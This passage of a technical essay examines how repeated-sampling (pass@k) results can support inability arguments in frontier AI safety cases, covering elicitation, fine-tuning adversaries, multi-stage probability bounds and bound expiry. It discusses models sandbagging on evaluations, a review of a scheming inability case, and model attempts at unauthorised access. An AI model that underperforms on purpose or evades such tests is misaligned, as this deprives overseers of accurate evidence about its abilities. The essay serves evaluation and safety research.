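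The adversary here is the model itself, so the argument can fail without anyone stealing or fine-tuning the model. Rare successes also matter because developers run their own models so many times. When Anthropic looked for further cases of unauthorised access, it searched about 481 million transcripts. If each had been an attempt at something the model manages once in ten million tries, about 48 would have succeeded, yet a test with a few hundred samples would almost certainly have produced no successes.

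METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and covers Anthropic's claims about AI that automates AI research. METR, which had access to extensive unpublished data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Evidently, a developer and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when they agree that it isn't yet dangerous.

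The table compares the main approaches.

| Who, and which model | Sampling or training | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss | Trained it for biology and hacking; about 12 attempts per hacking challenge, extrapolated to hundreds | Below OpenAI's High level |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Four or five attempts on some hacking tests; helpful-only version for the hardest biology tests | Critical in hacking, High in biology |
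| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Helpful-only version, for influence campaigns | Well below the level needed to run one alone |
| Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind's models | Capability tests with set thresholds | No safeguards needed if the ability is absent |
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | At least ten runs per virology question; versions with and without safeguards | Highly capable, but no clear jump in biology |
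| METR, GPT-4 | Best of eight actions at each step, chosen by a fine-tuned model | Gain of eight points over the release, so add a margin |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Ten attempts at a 32-step exercise; no fine-tuning | Strongest open-weight model at hacking, behind the best closed ones |

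## Using a sampling bound in a safety case

A developer who releases a model because it did badly on dangerous tasks is making an inability argument, even if nobody has written out the steps. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) writes them out for hacking. A pass@k result would sit near the bottom of that argument, and it can support the conclusion only if the steps above it also hold.

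### From a broad claim to a test score

The top-level claim in the safety case is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. No test can check this directly, so Goemans and colleagues replace it with narrower claims until they reach some that a test result can support.

The developer starts with risk models, each combining an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues suggest concentrating on the easiest risk models, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag challenges, and measures how well different kinds of attacker do on them unaided. Finally, the developer tests the model and claims that it would not raise the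 non-expert to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

Each replacement needs its own justification. The model's failure on the challenges is weak evidence about real attacks unless both require similar skills. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model happens to do badly on.

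Repeated sampling bears mainly on one of the lowest-level claims in a safety case, that the testers brought out as much ability as the risk model requires. Goemans and colleagues divide the ways this claim can fail into sandbagging and "prosaic" underelicitation, where the testers didn't try hard enough. When the risk model includes sophisticated attackers, they want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until more effort brings diminishing returns. A thousand failed samples are some evidence that one particular setup doesn't work, but almost no evidence against sandbagging.

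Goemans and colleagues count supervised fine-tuning as evidence against both problems, but list defeaters for it too. A state may have better training data than the testers, such as a private collection of software flaws, and a model may fail to learn from demonstrations that don't suit it. They usually address these defeaters by setting a conservative threshold, so that a model scoring somewhat higher in the real world would still not be dangerous.

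*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, which divides the inability claim into capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the model has crossed none of them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a much stronger example of an inability claim, that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". No number of samples could establish that, because modification includes every possible kind of fine-tuning. Its template also counts trained refusals as an intrinsic limit on a model, which is a mistake for open-weight models because fine-tuning easily removes refusals.

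*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of one such argument, Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers spent about four person-months on it. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. They also doubted that behavioural tests alone could ever justify a decision with such high stakes.

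One response is to rely less on inability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts the same DeepMind case to depend mostly on oversight and other safeguards. It notes that many of the defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument on its own, and that there are strong reasons to drop that branch altogether. A developer who publishes the weights can't do this, because anyone who downloads them can switch off the external safeguards. That developer's safety case has to depend mostly on inability, even though an adversary with the weights has the most freedom to disprove it.

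### Whose abilities the bound covers

In his Redwood Research essay on elicitation, Clymer separates two purposes that evaluators often mix up. What he calls human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could achieve by prompting the model, training it or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do on its own if real use triggers behaviour that the tests did not.

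When the concern is human misuse, the test team stands in for the adversary and has to be at least as capable. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are probably more skilled. Evaluators then judge whether the team is good enough by comparing its labour and skill with the adversary's. They can express part of that comparison as a number of attempts, so pass@k is a natural metric to use.

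A sampling bound is much less useful in a safety case when the concern is the model's own behaviour. Clymer would train against deliberate underperformance, but this works only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms only on a task about colluding with other models, and that task is in the test set, training may not remove the underperformance. Training on the collusion task itself could instead teach the model to do something it would never have done unprompted. That would be a false alarm about the model's own behaviour, but not about an adversary, who could also train on the task.

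Even for people, the comparison holds only for a limited time. A developer probably can't assemble a team to stand in for what Clymer calls "the entirety of the ML research community", which will keep inventing better training methods and software after the release. He suggests forecasting these improvements and repeating the tests as they arrive. Once somebody publishes a new method, the contractors can use it too, so they keep their lead over the terrorists. But this plan assumes that the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result.

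### Can a test set an upper bound at all?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can't set an upper bound on a model's abilities, at least with current methods. Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed, but a failure is little evidence that it lacks the ability, because no principled method can show that they have brought out the model's best performance.

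The main example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the cases of a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then ran the same model with better supporting software, and the model exploited 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several.

Whether a large pass@k would have predicted this depends on how the original 5% success rate was spread across the flaws, which the average doesn't show. If the model had a 5% chance on every flaw, 24 samples per flaw would have been enough to reach 71%. If it always succeeded on one flaw in twenty and never on the others, no amount of sampling with the old software would have revealed what the new software could do.

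The argument is convincing against an unconditional bound. But Barnett and Thiergart make an exception in principle for misuse, where evaluators need to consider only what humans could elicit, not everything the model could do. The evaluators then have to be better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They may have an advantage if they alone can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage disappears if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. They also think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats.

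A developer can respond by making a narrower claim. It might say that a group with 10,000 attempts, $50,000 for computing, no specialist in the field and the models available in December 2026 is unlikely to raise the success rate on a certain task above 5% before June 2027. Others can test this claim and refute it if it is wrong. Decision-makers can also see which attackers it leaves out, such as a state with its own specialists. Publishing the weights gives attackers the same access as the evaluators, but not necessarily the same money, data or skill, so the bound can still hold after an open release.

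The bound is still not easy to establish. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) would have testers either come close to the model's ceiling or know how to extrapolate to it from the scores they observe, and it describes the science of doing this as nascent. METR (2024) recommends a less demanding approximation, in which testers try some basic elicitation, examine the remaining failures and judge which ones more effort would easily fix. Unlike pass@k, this approach treats an attempt that failed because the agent misused a tool differently from one that made no progress.

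### What a pass@k ceiling has to assume

To turn a low pass@k into a claim about fine-tuning, an evaluator needs at least six premises. Each has a check that could show it to be false.

| Premise | Check that could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Nothing is suppressing the ability | Remove refusals, then fine-tune on a few good demonstrations of the tested task |
| The grader recognises success | Run correct solutions, written in several different ways, through the grader |
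| The attempts match the adversary's budget | Raise the number of attempts and the token limit, and see whether the score still rises |
| The testers have measured each stage, and every route to the goal passes through those stages | Grade complete runs by their result alone, and look for successes that skipped a stage |
| The adversary has no outside teacher | Fine-tune on solutions from the best available model or expert, and supply reference documents |
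| No easier task teaches the skill | Train on easier or related tasks that a computer can grade, then retest |

A good result makes a premise more plausible without proving it, but a single bad result can defeat it. For instance, fine-tuning on demonstrations unlocked most of the password-locked models, but human demonstrations don't always suit a model. Clymer notes that AI agents in one set of research tasks checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to imitate the experts might do worse than one using its own methods.

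The budget premise is easy to get wrong because an adversary can use extra compute for longer attempts as well as for more of them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 report by the UK institute that tested Kimi K3, measured how success changes with the number of tokens an agent may use. Agents solved about 8% of its short hacking tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. In a much longer exercise, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

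Suppose an evaluator has a billion tokens for that longer exercise. A thousand attempts of a million tokens each would all fail, and the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.3%, but twenty attempts of 50 million tokens each might include several successes. The 0.3% limit would be correct for agents that stop after a million tokens but could be far too low for agents that run longer. AISI is therefore trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve has stopped rising as its compute increases.

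Developers rarely say what budget they assume. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to extrapolate its elicitation effort to the resources of the actors in its threat models. The reviewers gave the company 75% on this criterion but wanted to know what those resources were and how much compute it used for fine-tuning.

Measuring by stages avoids the enormous underestimate in the earlier 20-step calculation, but it can still underestimate the success rate. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared the product of the stage success rates with the success rate on complete runs for ten tasks. The two agreed well when a run counted as a success only if it completed every stage in order. When the researchers graded only the final answer, as an attacker would, the product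 was too low on seven of the ten tasks, and the true rate lay outside its 97.5% confidence interval. The agents had found other routes to the answer, even though the researchers had chosen tasks whose steps depend heavily on one another.

The evaluator also has to know what a failure costs the adversary. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tasks with several stages on which a model has failed every test. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance of completing m stages within B tries is at most

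(B − m + 1) × p1 × p2 × … × pm

where p1 to pm are the success rates of the stages and each try is at a single stage. If the agent keeps every stage it has completed, and all the stages have the same small rate p, the chance is roughly

(B × p)^m / m!

as long as B × p is also small. Doubling the number of tries then multiplies the risk by about 2^m instead of 2.

They apply this to a test in which two early Gemini models failed all ten tries at each of four stages. If every failure erases all progress, those 40 failures support 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for at least 169 tries. If the agent can save its progress, they support that bound for only 10 tries. An adversary with a copy of the weights can usually save the state of a computer task and return to it, so the smaller figure is often the relevant one.

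Both figures assume that no try is more likely to succeed than the tests indicated, whatever happened on earlier tries. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails if the agent improves along the way. Fine-tuning is such an improvement, so their result limits what an adversary could do by sampling the unmodified model, but not by training it.

If all six premises in the table hold, the evaluator can conclude that the adversary probably won't find a success to train on. But training can sometimes start without one, as it did when Sun and colleagues gave partial credit for Manufactoria programs. The evaluator should therefore check the failures for partial progress. If some failed attempts get noticeably further than others, the evaluator needs to split the stage into smaller ones and measure each separately.

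### A five-stage example

Suppose evaluators use a harmless five-stage programming project as a stand-in for a dangerous one. They run the model on each stage 1,000 times, always from a correct starting state. The model succeeds 30% of the time on each of the first four stages and never on the last.

The 95% upper limit on the success rate for the last stage is 0.3%. If an adversary can make 10,000 attempts at that stage, the expected number of successes could be as high as 30, which would be plenty to train on. Reducing that number to 0.1 requires an upper limit of one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 test attempts with no successes to establish.

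| | After 1,000 failures | After 300,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for the last stage | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| Expected successes in 10,000 attempts | up to 30 | up to 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one success | up to nearly 100% | up to 9.5% |
| Groups of 16 attempts containing a success | up to 1 in 21 | up to 1 in 6,250 |

These figures assume that the adversary can start every attempt at the last stage. An adversary who saves each completed stage needs only about 13 tries to get there the first time. One who had to start over after every failure would reach the last stage in 0.8% of runs. In 10,000 runs, that adversary would make 81 attempts at the last stage and could expect at most 0.24 successes.

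The evaluators could have divided their original 5,000 attempts better. A hundred attempts at each of the easier stages would have been enough to show that the model often succeeds there. If the remaining 4,600 attempts had gone to the last stage and all failed, they would have lowered that stage's limit from 0.3% to 0.07%.

Making 300,000 attempts would cost about $2,200 at the lower of the two prices per attempt that Brown and colleagues listed in 2024. That is affordable, but it would only measure the unmodified model more precisely. A trial fine-tuning run would measure how the model performs after training, which those samples can't do. The evaluators might write solutions to 50 variants of the last stage, train the model on 40 of them, and have the model attempt each of the other 10 variants 100 times.

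Suppose the trained model succeeds on 20% of those attempts. If training also raises the success rate on each of the other four stages to 90%, the model completes the whole project about 13% of the time. The limit of one in 100,000 could still be accurate for the original model, but it does not bound what this adversary could do.

If the trained model fails all 1,000 attempts, the evaluators have better evidence of inability, but the limit on its average success rate is again 0.3%, and the limit for any single variant is about 3%. They should also try reinforcement learning with partial credit, and continue training through any plateau like the one in the Manufactoria run.

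The evaluators then need a margin in case they have underestimated the adversary. Allowing for ten times as many attempts raises the number of failures they need from 300,000 to 3 million. This protects against an adversary with more compute but not one with better demonstrations, so the evaluators could also train the model on several times as many solutions as they think the adversary could obtain. They could also set a conservative threshold. If a 10% success rate on the whole project would be dangerous, they might abandon the inability argument once a trained version reaches 1%.

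This argument doesn't cover an adversary who can do the last stage without the model. With saved progress, the model would soon complete the first four stages, and a person with the right skill could then do the last one. The evaluators therefore have to assess whether that stage is hard for people too.

### Proof, screen or warning

A low pass@k is weak proof of inability because all six premises have to hold, and they concern the adversary, the grader and other models as much as the model under test. It is most useful for a closed model that customers can sample from but not fine-tune. The developer knows how many attempts a customer can make and can limit them, so it can set k to match. For an open-weight model, pass@k can only supplement the kind of fine-tuning OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

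Using pass@k as a screen is less demanding than using it as a bound. Suppose a developer has 200 proxy tasks and can do 20 fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning would reveal little about tasks the model usually solves on the first attempt. Tasks with rare successes are good candidates for reinforcement learning, while those with no successes need demonstrations, reference documents or partial credit.

The Manufactoria experiments showed that a model can learn a task through training even if it had no successes beforehand. The developer could therefore use most of the 20 runs on tasks with rare successes and a few on randomly chosen tasks with none. A success in any of those few runs would show that the screen had missed a task the model could learn. If five such runs all failed, the same training might still work on as many as 45% of the tasks with no successes, so those failures wouldn't be enough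 to show that the screen is reliable.

A high pass@k is the most dependable result of the three. Hidden abilities, better teachers, longer attempts and related training tasks can all make the model more dangerous than the score indicates, so they strengthen the warning from a high score. The evaluator mainly has to rule out lucky guesses, faulty grading and memorised answers. The tasks must also resemble the real danger. Barnett and Thiergart similarly write that evaluations can indicate "the latest point at which action must be taken".

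In the five-stage example, the warning comes from the four stages the model can do, each with a pass@10 of 97%. A developer who reported only the zero success rate on the complete project would have hidden that warning.

### Why the bound needs an expiry date

Engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until decommissioning, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. For AI, Barrett and colleagues want developers to state how long a safety case is valid and why, and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They point out that developers are working to give their models some of the abilities that the safety case relies on the models not having.

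A bound on fine-tuning can stop holding even if nobody changes the model, because the adversary's budget buys more each year. AISI measured hacking tasks by how long they take a human, and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, the same increase raised it from about 2 hours to 14. If the price of a token fell by 95%, an adversary with the same money could therefore attempt much longer tasks with the same weights.

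For the number of attempts, a simple formula gives the time a margin lasts:

years = ln(margin) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

A margin of ten times the adversary's current number of attempts lasts one year if the cost of an attempt falls tenfold a year, and about two years if it falls threefold a year. These are upper limits on how long the bound could last, because they account for cheaper computing but not better methods.

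Teachers also improve, and they do so in jumps. In July 2026, Kimi K3 got six steps further on average through the 32-step exercise than the previous best open-weight model. Any earlier bound that assumed no open model could demonstrate those six steps would have needed a new test that month. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones, so a teacher that looks inadequate with little compute may be good enough with more.

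The developer should therefore give the bound an expiry date and also name events that would end it sooner, such as an open model succeeding at the stage where the tested model always failed, or new software producing a jump like Naptime's. Someone has to watch for these events and have the money to repeat the tests.

When the bound for a closed model expires, the developer tests the model again and, if the result is bad, adds safeguards or withdraws it. Goemans and colleagues include an emergency procedure for taking a model offline, but note that this doesn't work for an open model, whose safety case therefore needs more foresight from the start. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their review, and all of those copies will keep working after a bound expires. The developer of an open model has to forecast before release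 how long the bound will last, and judge whether the people who would have to defend against misuse can be ready by then.
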